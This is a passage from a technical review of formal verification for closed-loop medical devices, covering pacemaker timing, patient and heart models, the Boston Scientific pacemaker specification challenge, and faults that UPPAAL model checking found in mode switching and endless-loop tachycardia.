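# Formal verification of medical devices: pacemakers, infusion pumps and the patients they act on

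## What is verified when a medical device is verified

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, much of it done by computer, to show that a system meets a precisely written requirement in every situation the requirement covers. Testing checks only how the system behaves on inputs that engineers have chosen. Since the 2000s, researchers have tried formal verification on medical devices whose software acts on a patient's body without waiting for a doctor. The software's actions change the body, which changes what the software senses next. Proving that the patient stays safe therefore requires a mathematical model of how the patient responds.

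### Three devices

A pacemaker is an implant for hearts that beat too slowly. The common dual-chamber type has two wires, called leads. One lead sits in the right atrium, the upper chamber that fills the right ventricle, and the other sits in the right ventricle, the lower chamber that pumps blood out of the heart. If a natural beat does not arrive by a deadline, the pacemaker sends a small electrical pulse that makes the heart muscle contract.

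An infusion pump pushes a drug into the body at a programmed rate. A patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump also has a button that the patient presses to get a dose of an opioid painkiller, within programmed limits. Too much opioid can stop a person's breathing.

An insulin controller is for people with diabetes who need insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm works out a dose and a pump delivers it. Engineers call this system an artificial pancreas. An overdose of insulin can leave the wearer unconscious within hours, and too little insulin over years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

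### How often software is the fault

Recalls of devices already on the market gave researchers much of their motivation. Jiang, Pajic and colleagues open *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker* by stating that the share of device recalls caused by software grew from 10% to 21% between 1996 and 2006. They add that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued 23 recalls of its most serious class in the first half of 2010, at least six of them caused by software defects.

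The rise from 10% to 21% is hard to confirm. Jiang and colleagues cite only the FDA's public list of recalls, and other counts depend heavily on what they include. Alemzadeh (2013) found 1,210 "computer-related" recalls among 5,294 between 2006 and 2011, or 22.9%, but that category includes more than software. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports a software root cause in 3,715 of 43,100 recalls, about 9%. That count pools many years and covers only devices that reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which excludes pacemakers because they need stricter approval. The omission probably matters because battery and software malfunctions predominate in implantable pacemakers and defibrillators, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled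 Medical Devices* (2026).

Sedgwick's *Recall Index 2026 Edition 1* (2026), from a claims consultancy, attributes 24 of 219 US device recalls in the first quarter of 2026 to software (11%), compared with 31 of 236 a year earlier (13%). Software was the leading cause between April and June 2025, with 44 of 251 recalls (nearly 18%), as the trade magazine 24x7 reported from an earlier edition. The share varies too much within a year to show a trend, but between a tenth and a fifth of recalls is a fair estimate. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit for the US Congress, counts 3,934 device recalls over the fiscal years 2020 to 2024, about 9% of them in the most serious class. None of these counts shows how many of the software faults a proof would have caught.

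### Controller, plant and specification

Control engineers divide a system of this kind into a controller and a plant. The controller is the device software that decides, for example, when to pace the heart or how much drug to give. The plant is the patient, or the organ the device acts on. *Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, Ayoub and colleagues, 2016) describes ordinary hospital care in the same terms, with the caregiver as controller, the bedside devices as sensors and actuators, and the patient as plant. When software takes over the caregiver's routine decisions, the system becomes a closed loop, in which the device senses the patient, acts, and senses the result of its own action.

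The specification states precisely what the device, or the device and patient together, must always or never do. If it covers only the device, meeting it does not ensure that the patient is safe. For example, the specification of a PCA pump may cap the number of doses the pump will deliver, however often the button is pressed, and the pump can respect that cap while the patient stops breathing. Lee and colleagues list several ways this happens: a nurse loads the wrong concentration of drug, the person programming the pump overestimates how much the patient can tolerate, or someone other than the patient presses the button.

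Pacemakers can also do harm when nobody has made a mistake. Normally the heart's electrical signal runs from the atria down to the ventricles, and a dual-chamber pacemaker imitates this. After each atrial beat it waits (150 milliseconds in the settings that Jiang and colleagues used), then paces the ventricle if the ventricle has not already beaten. In some hearts the signal can also travel backwards. Suppose an early ventricular beat sends a signal back up that reaches the atrium 200 milliseconds later. The pacemaker registers an atrial beat, waits 150 milliseconds and paces the ventricle. The paced beat sends another signal back up, and the cycle repeats.

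Each round would take 350 milliseconds, but the pacemaker's upper rate limit here requires at least 400 milliseconds between a ventricular beat and the next paced one. The heart therefore settles at 150 beats a minute, even if the patient is at rest. Cardiologists call this endless-loop tachycardia (tachycardia is an abnormally fast heart rate). The pacemaker followed all its rules, pacing the ventricle after every atrial beat it detected and staying within its upper rate limit. Jiang and colleagues point out that open-loop testing, in which the inputs do not depend on what the device does, cannot reveal the problem. Modern pacemakers have extra algorithms to break the cycle.

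### Two ways to prove something, and a language for time

Model checking automatically explores every behaviour of a model. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and the possible moves between them, and a program follows every path. The program either confirms that a property holds or returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run that ends in a violation. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on software for artificial organs written partly by staff of a verification company, describes the counterexample as the most valuable product of model checking, because it gives engineers the exact sequence that breaks the system. The method's weakness is that the number of states multiplies with every component and every adjustable setting. Jiang and colleagues checked their pacemaker for only one set of timing values because checking all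 the permitted combinations was infeasible.

In theorem proving, the engineer states assumptions and a conclusion, and software checks each logical step between them, often finding many of the steps itself. Because the reasoning is symbolic, a single proof can cover infinitely many values of a quantity. Theorem proving usually takes more human effort, and a failed attempt does not always show whether the claim is false or the prover just failed to find a proof.

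Nearly everything a pacemaker must do depends on timing, so researchers often model it with timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. The states are called locations. All the clocks advance at the same speed, and a transition from one location to another, or back to the same one, can reset a clock to zero. A guard is a condition on the clocks that permits a transition. An invariant is a condition that must hold while the automaton stays in a location, so the automaton must take a transition before the condition becomes false.

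Take a stripped-down version of the timer that keeps a heart from beating too slowly. It has one location, Waiting, and one clock, t, which measures the milliseconds since the last ventricular beat. The invariant of Waiting is t ≤ 1000. Two transitions lead from Waiting back to Waiting, and both reset t to zero:

- one happens whenever the lead senses a natural beat;
- the other has the guard t ≥ 1000 and delivers a pacing pulse.

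The guard prevents pacing before a full second has passed and the invariant prevents waiting any longer, so without a natural beat the pulse comes at exactly 1000 milliseconds, or 60 beats a minute. Another automaton can model the heart. Its clock x restarts after every natural or paced beat, and it has a guard x ≥ a and an invariant x ≤ b, so the next natural beat comes at an unpredictable moment between a and b unless a pulse comes first. Jiang and colleagues built what they call a random heart model like this, joined it to a full pacemaker model, and used the model checker UPPAAL to confirm that the gap between ventricular beats never exceeds the limit. Clocks can take infinitely many values, so tools like UPPAAL group the values that allow the same future behaviour and explore the groups.

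### Why a crude heart can be good enough

If a is zero and b is infinity, the random heart may beat at any moment or never again. It can produce every sequence of beats that a human heart could send to the pacemaker, along with many that no heart could, such as fifty beats in a hundredth of a second. Such a model is called an over-approximation because it allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more.

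If the model includes every real behaviour, then whatever is true of all behaviours in the model is true of all real ones. So if the pacemaker keeps the gap between beats under a second for the random heart, it does so for every real heart, provided that the built pacemaker matches its model and its leads register beats correctly. A claim that some behaviour exists does not carry over, because the model can also include behaviours that no real heart has. For example, the model may contain a run in which the heart recovers its own rhythm, but that run may never occur in a patient. A counterexample may be unrealistic for the same reason, so somebody who knows hearts has to look at each one and decide whether it could happen.

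A very loose model also makes some true properties impossible to prove. The random heart model can race on its own, so nobody can use it to show that a pacemaker never drives a healthy heart too fast. Proving that requires a model that excludes unhealthy hearts. Every exclusion is a factual claim about hearts, and if the claim is wrong, R is no longer inside M and the proof no longer covers everyone.

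### The patient as a plant

Malhotra and colleagues cite proofs from other industries. On the driverless trains of Line 14 of the Paris Métro, proof replaced the testing of individual software units, and the developers report no faults since the line opened in 1998. They also cite the flight-control software of the Airbus A340 and A380, which analysts showed to be free of arithmetic and memory faults in every possible execution. These impressive results cover only the controller. The Airbus analysis does not establish whether the wing behaves as the engineers expect. Aircraft makers can treat that as a separate job because they design the wing, test it in a wind tunnel, fit the aircraft with as many sensors as they need, and build each aircraft to be very nearly the same as the last.

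Nobody designs the patient, and no complete set of equations describes one. The mLab research group at the University of Pennsylvania names the main difficulties in closed-loop care as insufficient understanding of how the body responds to treatment, uncertain parameters, and variability between patients. The patient's state is also poorly measured. In the group's study of a pump under automatic supervision, the supervisor receives heart rate and blood oxygen readings from a pulse oximeter, but the drug level in the body has to be estimated with a model. Lee and colleagues observe that closed-loop devices have mostly been limited to organs that are relatively well understood, such as the heart.

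The simplest model of a drug in the body treats the patient as one well-stirred container, or compartment:

dC/dt = u/V − kC

Here C is the concentration of the drug, u the rate at which the pump delivers it, V the volume through which it spreads, and k the elimination rate, the fraction of the drug that the body clears per hour. If the patient starts with none, the solution is C(t) = (u/(Vk))(1 − e^(−kt)). The concentration rises toward u/(Vk), the level at which the body clears the drug as fast as the pump delivers it.

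Suppose two patients each receive 2 milligrams of a drug an hour, with V = 100 litres for both, but k is 0.4 per hour in the first and 0.1 in the second. The concentration levels off at 50 micrograms per litre in the first patient, who eliminates the drug faster, and at 200 in the second. After one hour the concentrations are about 16 and 19, and a nurse watching for side effects would be unlikely to notice the difference. If the danger line is 100 micrograms per litre, the second patient crosses it after about seven hours on an infusion that is harmless to the first. The value of k can also drift within one patient, for instance as the kidneys fail.

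Timed automata cannot directly express an equation like this one, because their clocks advance only at a constant speed. UPenn mLab therefore analysed a detailed continuous model with uncertain parameters, then used over-approximation again by model checking a simpler timed automaton whose timing was more conservative than the continuous model's.

Theorem proving can deal with the equation as it stands. If no patient has a volume below V_min or an elimination rate below k_min, then a concentration that starts below u/(V_min k_min) never rises above it, because at that level clearance is at least as fast as delivery. The proof takes two lines of algebra and covers the infinitely many possible patients within these bounds. With V_min at 100 litres and k_min at 0.1 per hour, a pump that never exceeds 1 milligram an hour keeps all of them under the danger line, but the faster eliminator now gets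 only a quarter of the permitted concentration and may still be in pain.

Mehak Makhija, a validation specialist at Baxter Healthcare, warns in the white paper by Malhotra and colleagues that a proof is only as good as the requirements and the model behind it. The proof in this example depends on the one-compartment equation, which is a simplification, and on the number 0.1, which has to come from measurements of people. Later researchers assembled virtual cohorts, sets of parameter values meant to represent a population, partly to find such numbers. If a patient's k is 0.05, the theorem remains true, but the patient's concentration still climbs towards 200.

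## The Boston Scientific pacemaker specification and the challenge built on it

A proof about a pacemaker has to start from a written statement of what the pacemaker should do. Boston Scientific's *PACEMAKER System Specification* (2007) gave researchers such a statement for a real device, an earlier model. The company released it for academic use only and disclaimed any use of it in a product.

The Software Quality Research Laboratory at McMaster University in Canada then built a public challenge on the specification. Its *Pacemaker Formal Methods Challenge* allowed entrants to submit complete pacemaker software for a specified microcontroller, a formal requirements document, or anything in between. The laboratory also planned a mock licensing process so that entrants could practise assembling evidence for a regulator and others could compare the entries on a common basis. According to *The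 Educational Value of Grand Challenge Problems* (Wassyng, Lawford and Hatcliff, 2013), Brian Larson, who had arranged the specification's release for Boston Scientific, worked with a student class at the University of Minnesota on a reference hardware design, and Lawford manufactured and sold 50 modified units.

### Eighteen modes and twenty-five settings

A doctor first chooses the pacemaker's operating mode, identified by a code of three or four letters. The first letter gives the chamber the device paces and the second the chamber it senses: A for atrium, V for ventricle, D for both and O for neither. The third letter gives the response to a natural beat. With I (inhibited), the beat cancels the pulse that was due in that chamber. With T (triggered), it causes an immediate pulse in the same chamber. With D (tracked), an atrial beat starts a timer for a ventricular pulse. With O, the device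 does not respond. A fourth letter, R, means the device also adjusts its rate to the wearer's movement. In VVI mode, for example, the pacemaker senses the ventricle and paces it only if no natural beat comes in time. The dual-chamber behaviour described in the previous section is DDD. The specification lists 18 such modes, besides Off.

The doctor can then adjust up to 25 parameters, depending on the mode. Some set the strength of the pulses or the sensitivity of the leads, but the ones that matter most for verification concern timing:

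- The lower rate limit is the number of pulses per minute that the device delivers when it senses no natural beats.
- The upper rate limit is the cap that held the endless loop to 150 beats a minute.
- The AV delay is the time from an atrial beat to the ventricular pulse that follows it.
- A refractory period is a stretch of time after a beat during which the device ignores what it senses in a chamber.

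One refractory period, abbreviated PVARP, can prevent endless-loop tachycardia by making the pacemaker ignore the atrium for a set time after each ventricular beat. In the earlier example, the backward signal reached the atrium 200 milliseconds after the ventricular beat, so a PVARP of 250 milliseconds would keep the loop from starting. But the pacemaker also ignores the atrium during the AV delay. With an AV delay of 150 milliseconds, it would ignore the atrium for 400 milliseconds of every cycle and could not follow a natural atrial rate above 150 beats a minute. A PVARP of 350 milliseconds would protect patients whose backward signal is slower, but would lower that limit to 120 beats a minute. The right setting depends on the patient's heart. Boston Scientific reduces the trade-off with an option that lengthens the PVARP for one cycle after a premature ventricular beat.

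### Where the document is vague

Some requirements are easy to formalise. In emergency pacing, for instance, the device must deliver 65 pulses a minute with a tolerance of 8 milliseconds, so the gap between pulses must be between about 915 and 931 milliseconds.

The rules for an abnormally fast atrial rhythm are much looser. The pacemaker should detect the rhythm and stop following it. In Boston Scientific's specification, an episode begins when the intervals between atrial beats are "predominately, but not exclusively, faster than URL" (the upper rate limit), and ends when they are "mostly, but not exclusively, faster than URL". These conditions mean almost the same thing, although they should lead to opposite decisions. The second was probably meant to read "slower". Even with that correction, a programmer would have to decide what share of the intervals counts as "predominately" and how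 many beats to examine.

Rules that are clear on their own can also conflict. In tracked modes, an atrial beat must cause a ventricular pulse after the AV delay, but the upper rate limit forbids a pulse too soon after the last ventricular beat. If an atrial beat comes early, the pacemaker cannot satisfy both rules. The specification also restricts tracking to atrial rates between the lower and upper rate limits, but these definitions do not settle whether the pacemaker should delay or skip the pulse after an early beat.

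Entrants ran into such problems repeatedly. Leemans and Amálio, in *Modelling a Cardiac Pacemaker Visually and Formally*, report "many omissions, ambiguities and inconsistencies", which they often resolved by consulting the cardiology literature. Luu, Man and Quan, in *Modeling and Verification of Safety Critical Systems*, left out the response to a racing atrium because they found the description too abstract. Finding these gaps was useful, because a programmer might have filled them with a guess. The gaps also make the entries harder to compare, since groups that filled them differently were not verifying quite the same pacemaker.

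### What the entrants modelled and proved

Gomes and Oliveira wrote the requirements in Z, a notation that describes a system's state and operations in the language of set theory. Their model covers the pulse generator, the sensor, timing and battery power. Poppleton and Rezazadeh report in *Modelling the Pacemaker in Event-B* that Gomes and Oliveira used the theorem prover ProofPower-Z to prove that the model has a consistent starting state and that every operation has a defined result in all circumstances. A model could pass both checks and still pace at the wrong moment. Luu and colleagues describe the same work more generously, as a proof that the formal specification satisfies the informal requirements. The narrower account is more credible, because a theorem prover can only work on a formal translation of the English requirements, and nothing checks that translation.

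Macedo, Larsen and Fitzgerald used the Vienna Development Method (VDM), whose models can often run like programs. They began with an abstract model, then made it sequential, then concurrent, and finally distributed it over several processors with real-time behaviour. They tested the models by running scenarios, such as a heart that stops producing beats, and checking that the pulses came at the right times. This testing happens before anyone has written the device's software. They did not prove that each version preserved the behaviour of the one before. The work grew out of a master's thesis, and the model that Macedo describes in *PacemakerSeqPP* as the last of the series is still available as an example for users of the Overture VDM tool.

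Event-B is another notation based on set theory. A model consists of variables and events, and the events have guards, as the transitions of a timed automaton do. The engineer states invariants, which in Event-B are conditions that must hold in every state the system can reach, and proves that no event breaks them. The engineer then adds detail in stages called refinements, and proves at each stage that the more detailed model does nothing the simpler one forbids.

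Poppleton and Rezazadeh start their model of AAI, the mode that paces and senses only the atrium, with three states: Refractory, Monitoring and Pacing. The model may move from Monitoring to either of the other two, and nothing yet determines which. The first refinement adds a flag that records a natural beat, and allows pacing only if the flag is not set. The second adds a clock that cannot advance past the next deadline until the event due then has happened. Because the timing values are generic, replacing the atrial periods and signals with ventricular ones produces a model of VVI. Méry and Singh had used Event-B before them, but modelled each mode separately and dealt with timing from the start.

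Refinement preserves whatever the engineer proved at earlier stages, which may be very little. In Poppleton and Rezazadeh's first model, the only invariant restricts the state variable to legal values, so the proof does not yet exclude any dangerous behaviour.

Luu and colleagues covered the most modes with automatic proof. They described all 18 as processes with timing operators such as "wait" and "timeout", and checked them with their own model checker, PAT. For every mode, they checked that the model never reaches a deadlock (a state from which it cannot continue), stays within the rate limits and keeps to the refractory periods. They also checked the AV delay and the adjustment to movement in the modes that have them. Every property held. The largest check they report, on the refractory periods in DDDR, explored 285,941 states in 33 seconds on an ordinary computer.

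These checks are weaker than the results suggest. In the published VVI model, an event named paceV immediately follows every natural ventricular beat the device senses. Under Boston Scientific's definitions, a sensed natural beat should cancel the pulse in VVI and trigger one immediately in VVT. Luu and colleagues may have used paceV as a label for any ventricular beat, natural or paced. If they meant a real pulse, their VVI model is wrong, and it passed because none of the properties they checked in that mode requires a natural beat to cancel a pulse.

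Leemans and Amálio drew their model as diagrams in the Visual Contract Language (VCL), from which a tool can generate Z. They claim that its 113 operations cover all the functions in the document. However, the model contains only one invariant, and they were still validating the model against the requirements. The main result was therefore the list of defects in the source document.

### The missing heart

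Boston Scientific discusses patients in the document's advice to doctors. In the section on contraindications, it warns that slow backward conduction in some patients can cause pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, the family of fast rhythms that includes the endless loop, and that reprogramming may not control it. The requirements themselves concern what the device senses and delivers, and include no model of how a heart produces beats or responds to a pulse.

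Wang's McMaster thesis, *Identification and Documentation of Environmental Assumptions for the PACEMAKER System* (2012), which Wassyng co-supervised, addresses this gap. Wang argues that medical device specifications often leave out the biological part because the industry assumes that its design engineers are also experts in the relevant medicine. A software researcher who downloads the pacemaker specification lacks that expertise.

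Wang's remedy was to identify the system's boundaries and write down what the designers assume at each one. At the boundary with the heart, the assumptions concern the electrical signal, the heart's natural pacemakers, interference from other parts of the body and how much energy is safe to apply. Others concern the leads, the sensing circuit, the battery and the magnet that doctors use to check the battery. If a lead broke, for instance, the earlier proof about the gap between beats would no longer apply. The written assumptions may still be false, but engineers can use them to see what they need to measure.

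Luu and colleagues included a very limited heart model. In each cycle the heart beats normally, misses the atrial beat, the ventricular beat or both, or delays one of the two. No beat comes early, so this heart cannot race. Its timing also stays the same whether or not the pacemaker has just delivered a pulse, so the model does not close the loop between device and patient. Unlike the random heart of Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, it is not an over-approximation, because it excludes some behaviour of real hearts. It has neither the early ventricular beat that starts endless-loop tachycardia nor the backward signal that sustains it, so no check on this model could have found that tachycardia. Most of the other entrants did not model a heart, but the University of Pennsylvania group made the heart its main subject.

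### A manufacturer's own design

In a study summarised by Luu and colleagues, Wiggelinkhuizen worked on firmware designs from the pacemaker maker Vitatron instead of the public Boston Scientific specification. Using the model checkers mCRL2 and UPPAAL, he first combined a model of the firmware with a formal model of the heart. The checks succeeded for low to average heart rates, but at high rates the number of states grew too large for the tools, a problem known as state explosion. He then checked one part of the design that depended little on outside variables, and soon found a deadlock that was already known.

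The second result shows that model checking can find a real fault in a commercial design, although a known fault is easier to find than an unknown one. The first is more discouraging. Endless-loop tachycardia happens at high heart rates, where the full model was too large to check. The part that the tools could check had little connection to the patient. Luu and colleagues could check all 18 modes in seconds partly because their model was so small. By comparison, *Translating a VDM Model of a Medical Device into Kapture* (Hare, Freitas and Pierce, 2025) cites an estimate of 80,000 to 100,000 lines of code for the software in pacemakers and defibrillators.

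### What came of the challenge

By 2013 more than ten institutions were working on the pacemaker challenge. Wassyng and colleagues, who include two of its McMaster organisers, nevertheless concluded that it was not focused enough and that this had hurt them. The open terms of entry probably contributed to the lack of focus. A grand challenge needs a goal that people can recognise when they reach it, and it is hard to say when anyone has solved the problem if a requirements document and a working device both count as entries. Running the challenge also took more resources than the organisers had.

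The pacemaker challenge was unexpectedly successful as teaching material. Third-year students at McMaster received formal requirements for the VVI pacing mode and had one semester to design, build and test it. Four student groups took on the pacemaker in an international software engineering competition, and one won the prize for best use of formal methods. VVI suits a course because it is small and, unlike the challenge as a whole, has a clear end point.

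In February 2014 Méry, Schätz and Wassyng gathered researchers for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. In their announcement, Dagstuhl's *The Pacemaker Challenge* (2014), they conceded that many formal approaches do not work well on industrial applications. They had drawn up criteria for comparing the entries and planned to publish the comparison, along with a joint book. Seven years after the specification's release, then, the entrants still lacked the common basis for comparison that SQRL had promised at the start. The organisers also put the effect of unspecified environmental assumptions on the agenda. They wanted regulators and practitioners to take part, but the 24 listed participants came mostly from universities and research institutes, with a few from software and engineering companies. None gave a regulator or a pacemaker manufacturer as an affiliation.

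### An epilepsy implant in 2025

Newer tools are meant to make formal specifications easier to write and read. In Kapture, an engineer fills in English templates ("if the device is in this state and this event occurs, then...") and the tool converts them into a formal process notation. Hare and colleagues used Kapture to translate an existing VDM model of CANDO, an experimental brain implant for epilepsy. The implant monitors brain activity and shines light on genetically modified neurons to prevent seizures, so it is a closed-loop device like a pacemaker.

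Hare, who did most of the work, had no previous experience of formal methods and finished in eight weeks. The result has 113 requirements, which the team estimates cover over 90% of the VDM model, though they admit that coverage is hard to measure. To test the requirements, they generated runs of the VDM model for every possible starting command, worked out by hand what the Kapture requirements implied in each case, and found that the two matched. They also found that they had used the wrong template for many requirements, confusing conditions that cause a change with conditions that only have to hold at the time. They left automatic verification for later.

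The speed is encouraging, but a match between the two models shows only that they agree, and any mistake in the VDM original would carry over. The original describes how the implant's controller exchanges commands and data packets with the light-emitting probes. Hare and colleagues mention the danger that a light stuck on could warm the surrounding brain tissue. Checking for that would also require a model of the tissue, but the translated model describes only the command interface.

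## Heart models made of timed automata, and what they revealed about pacemakers

A heartbeat starts in the sinoatrial node, a patch of tissue at the top of the right atrium that fires periodically by itself. The signal spreads through the atria, slows at the atrioventricular (AV) node so that the ventricles have time to fill, and then runs quickly through the ventricles. The leads of a dual-chamber pacemaker detect only when the signal passes two points, one in an atrium and one in a ventricle, and the software has to infer everything else from the order of these events and the time between them. Jiang (2016) lists this limited view among the main difficulties of the field.

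The limited view partly helps anyone building a heart model, because the model only has to produce event times at two points. But very different conditions of the heart can produce the same event times.

### The timers of a dual-chamber pacemaker

Jiang and colleagues built their 2012 model of the DDD mode from five timers, each of them a timed automaton. They used typical clinical settings:

| Timer | Setting | Effect |
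|---|---|---|
| AV delay | 150 ms | Paces the ventricle this long after an atrial beat, unless a natural ventricular beat comes first |
| Lower rate interval | 1000 ms | Sets the longest gap between ventricular beats |
| Upper rate interval | 400 ms | Holds back a ventricular pulse until this long after the last ventricular beat |
| Atrial refractory period (PVARP) | 100 ms, with blanking for 50 ms | Stops atrial signals soon after a ventricular beat from starting an AV delay |
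| Ventricular refractory period | 150 ms | Ignores ventricular signals soon after a ventricular beat |

During blanking, which is part of the atrial refractory period, the device does not register atrial signals. During the rest of the period, it registers them and can use them for diagnosis, but does not respond with a pulse.

To maintain the lower rate interval of 1000 milliseconds, the device paces the atrium if no atrial beat comes within 850 milliseconds of the last ventricular beat. The ventricular pulse follows after the AV delay of 150 milliseconds. If a natural atrial beat comes 200 milliseconds after a ventricular beat, the AV delay ends at 350 milliseconds. Pacing the ventricle then would exceed the upper rate limit, so the device waits until 400 milliseconds to pace it. Boston Scientific's public specification left open whether to delay or skip such a pulse, and this model delays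 it.

### Two properties that hold for every heart

The random heart model, described in the first section, has one automaton for each chamber, with its own minimum and maximum wait between beats. The model does not connect the two chambers. If the waits have no limits, the model covers every input a pacemaker could receive.

Jiang and colleagues then stated two properties that any pacemaker should satisfy in any heart:

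- two successive ventricular beats, natural or paced, are never more than 1000 milliseconds apart;
- the device never paces the ventricle less than 400 milliseconds after the last ventricular beat.

The upper limit applies only to paced beats because a pacemaker cannot slow down a heart that races on its own. To check each property, they added a monitor, an extra automaton that measures the gap between events without influencing them. For the lower limit, they gave UPPAAL a formula equivalent to A[] (second beat implies t ≤ 1000), where t is the measured gap and A[] means "in every state the system can reach". Both properties held.

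Both properties are weak, though, because endless-loop tachycardia satisfies them. During it, the pacemaker paces the ventricle every 400 milliseconds and never faster. Jiang and colleagues call cases like this, in which the heart would have been safe without the device, "unsafe transitions". As the first section noted, finding them requires a model restricted to healthy hearts.

### A late pulse after a mode switch

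In supraventricular tachycardia the atria beat abnormally fast, but the ventricles often keep a tolerable rhythm because the AV node recovers slowly and blocks many of the signals. Jiang and colleagues show a recording in which only every third atrial beat reaches the ventricles. A pacemaker in DDD mode undermines this protection because its AV delay acts as a second path from the atria to the ventricles, and this path needs no time to recover.

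The usual remedy is to switch to VDI mode, in which the device paces only the ventricle and stops following the atrium. Boston Scientific's specification requires only that the atrial intervals be "predominately" fast. Jiang and colleagues took a precise rule from one of the company's technical guides. Each atrial interval shorter than 350 milliseconds (about 170 beats a minute) adds one to a counter, and each longer interval subtracts one. When the counter reaches eight, the device waits for eight more ventricular beats and switches to VDI if the counter is still above zero. When the counter falls to zero, the device returns to DDD.

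With this feature added, the upper rate property still held but the lower rate property failed. In VDI mode, the lower rate timer delivers the ventricular pulse 1000 milliseconds after the last ventricular beat, while in DDD mode the AV timer delivers it 150 milliseconds after the last atrial beat. Suppose the device is in VDI mode and an atrial beat 900 milliseconds after the last ventricular beat brings the counter to zero. The device returns to DDD and starts an AV delay, which moves the pulse from 1000 to 1050 milliseconds. An atrial beat just before 1000 milliseconds would move the pulse to almost 1150, which is about 52 beats a minute and below the minimum of 60 that the doctor programmed.

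This cannot happen while the device stays in DDD, because it would pace the atrium at 850 milliseconds. Each mode keeps the lower limit by its own method, and the fault appears only when the device switches modes. A single gap of 1150 milliseconds is unlikely to harm anyone. Jiang and colleagues conclude more generally that a new safety feature can break a property that engineers have already proved for the rest of the system.

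### A mode switch that never happens

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether mode switching worked. They set the natural ventricular interval to between 500 and 800 milliseconds, so that the ventricles were neither racing nor slow enough to need pacing. Then they used UPPAAL to check whether the system had an endless run in which the ventricular gap never exceeded 400 milliseconds. They found such a run without mode switching, as expected, but it was still there with mode switching on, which should have eliminated it.

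They next restricted the atrial interval to between 100 and 200 milliseconds. Every interval was now fast, so the switch should eventually have occurred. UPPAAL found a run in which it never did, because some atrial beats fell within the blanking period, making two fast intervals look like one slow one.

The model's settings allow this to go on forever. Suppose the atria beat every 200 milliseconds, and one beat comes 20 milliseconds after a ventricular pulse. Blanking hides it. The next atrial beat, at 220 milliseconds, starts an AV delay that ends at 370, but the upper rate timer holds the ventricular pulse until 400. The following atrial beat comes at 420, again 20 milliseconds after a pulse, so blanking hides it too. The device registers atrial beats 400 milliseconds apart and counts every interval as slow, so the counter stays at zero while the atria beat 300 times a minute and the pacemaker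 drives the ventricles at 150.

A test engineer who played a recording of fast atrial beats into the device could easily miss this, because the hidden beats depend on when the device paces. Real pacemakers may not behave this way. In *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, a follow-up to the 2012 work, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues caution that they found both faults in their own model of the pacemaker. They could run such cases on a real device, but correcting the model afterwards would have required details of the manufacturer's software that they did not have.

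### The loop that the heart model left out

Endless-loop tachycardia, described in the first section, starts when an early ventricular beat sends a signal backwards to the atrium. The atrial refractory period in this model lasts only 100 milliseconds, so a backward signal that takes 200 milliseconds gets through and should start the loop.

To see whether the model contained the loop, Jiang and colleagues first made the random heart healthy by setting the natural intervals of both chambers above 400 milliseconds, so that it could not reach 150 beats a minute without the pacemaker. They then used UPPAAL to search for an endless run in which paced ventricular beats and sensed atrial beats alternate at the upper rate limit, and found none.

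This result does not hold for real hearts, in which the pacemaker can cause the tachycardia. In the model, only the atrium's own timer could produce an atrial beat, and it always waited more than 400 milliseconds. In a real heart, a signal from the ventricles can also activate the atrium. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a conduction component, which can carry each atrial beat down to the ventricle after a delay and each ventricular beat up to the atrium. The component may also fail to conduct, so the new model still allows every behavior of the old one. With backward conduction in the model, UPPAAL found the endless loop.

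The unrestricted random heart was a true over-approximation, because it could produce an atrial beat at any moment for any reason. Jiang and colleagues meant the restricted version to describe healthy hearts, but it described hearts whose chambers have no connection, and a healthy heart may well conduct backwards, from the ventricles to the atria. The restricted model therefore excluded real patients, and a proof on it did not apply to them. Backward conduction was also the worst thing to omit, because it is how the pacemaker's own pulse comes back to the pacemaker as an input.

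Jiang and colleagues recognised the negative result as wrong because cardiologists already knew about this tachycardia. They would have had no such warning about an unknown one. *High-Confidence Medical Device Software Development* (Jiang and Mangharam, 2015) presents a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to its possible causes, for a ventricular rate that is too fast. Two of the causes involve the pacemaker, which can pass a fast atrial rhythm on to the ventricles or form a loop with backward conduction. According to Jiang and Mangharam, the original hazard analysis missed both, and they were discovered only after the devices were on the market. A formal model written at that time would probably have missed them too, because its authors would have relied on the same medical knowledge.

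Open-loop testing also misses how the heart responds to the pacemaker. *Cyber-Physical Modeling of Implantable Cardiac Medical Devices* (Jiang, Pajic and Mangharam, 2011) describes its usual form, "tape testing", in which engineers play recorded heart signals into a pacemaker and each pulse looks like appropriate treatment.

### What the proof about the remedy covers

Boston Scientific's remedy checks for three signs: a ventricular rate at the upper limit, alternating paced ventricular and sensed atrial beats, and a steady delay between them. If the delay stays within 32 milliseconds of its first value for a set number of beats (sixteen in the 2012 description, eight in the follow-up), the device lengthens the PVARP to 500 milliseconds for one cycle. It then ignores the next backward signal, which stops the loop.

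Jiang and colleagues added a version of this algorithm and repeated the checks. Both rate properties held and the endless loop disappeared. But UPPAAL cannot store an old clock reading for later comparison, so they could not model the algorithm exactly. Their version checks whether the delay lies within a fixed range, which was 150 to 200 milliseconds in the follow-up. They chose the range to fit the conduction delay of their own heart model.

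Backward conduction takes a different time in each person, so the real algorithm compares each delay with an earlier one from the same patient. The proof shows that lengthening the PVARP breaks the loop in hearts whose delay is given to the detector in advance. It does not establish how well the real detector identifies a patient with an unusual or unsteady delay.

### A chain of heart models

The 2012 group had repaired the random heart by hand, adding one feature when one property needed it. The follow-up turned this into a method. Jiang and colleagues argue there that a heart model faces contradictory demands. It has to be detailed enough to tell one heart condition from another and general enough to cover every patient, but each added detail excludes some behaviour. Their answer was a chain of five models, from the most detailed to the most abstract:

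- H0 represents every small region of heart tissue by an automaton. After each activation, the region goes through a period in which nothing can activate it, then a period of partial recovery, then rest.
- H1 keeps only a few such nodes and joins them by paths that stand for conduction delays. In its reduced form it has three nodes (atrium, AV node and ventricle) and two paths.
- H2 merges partial recovery with rest.
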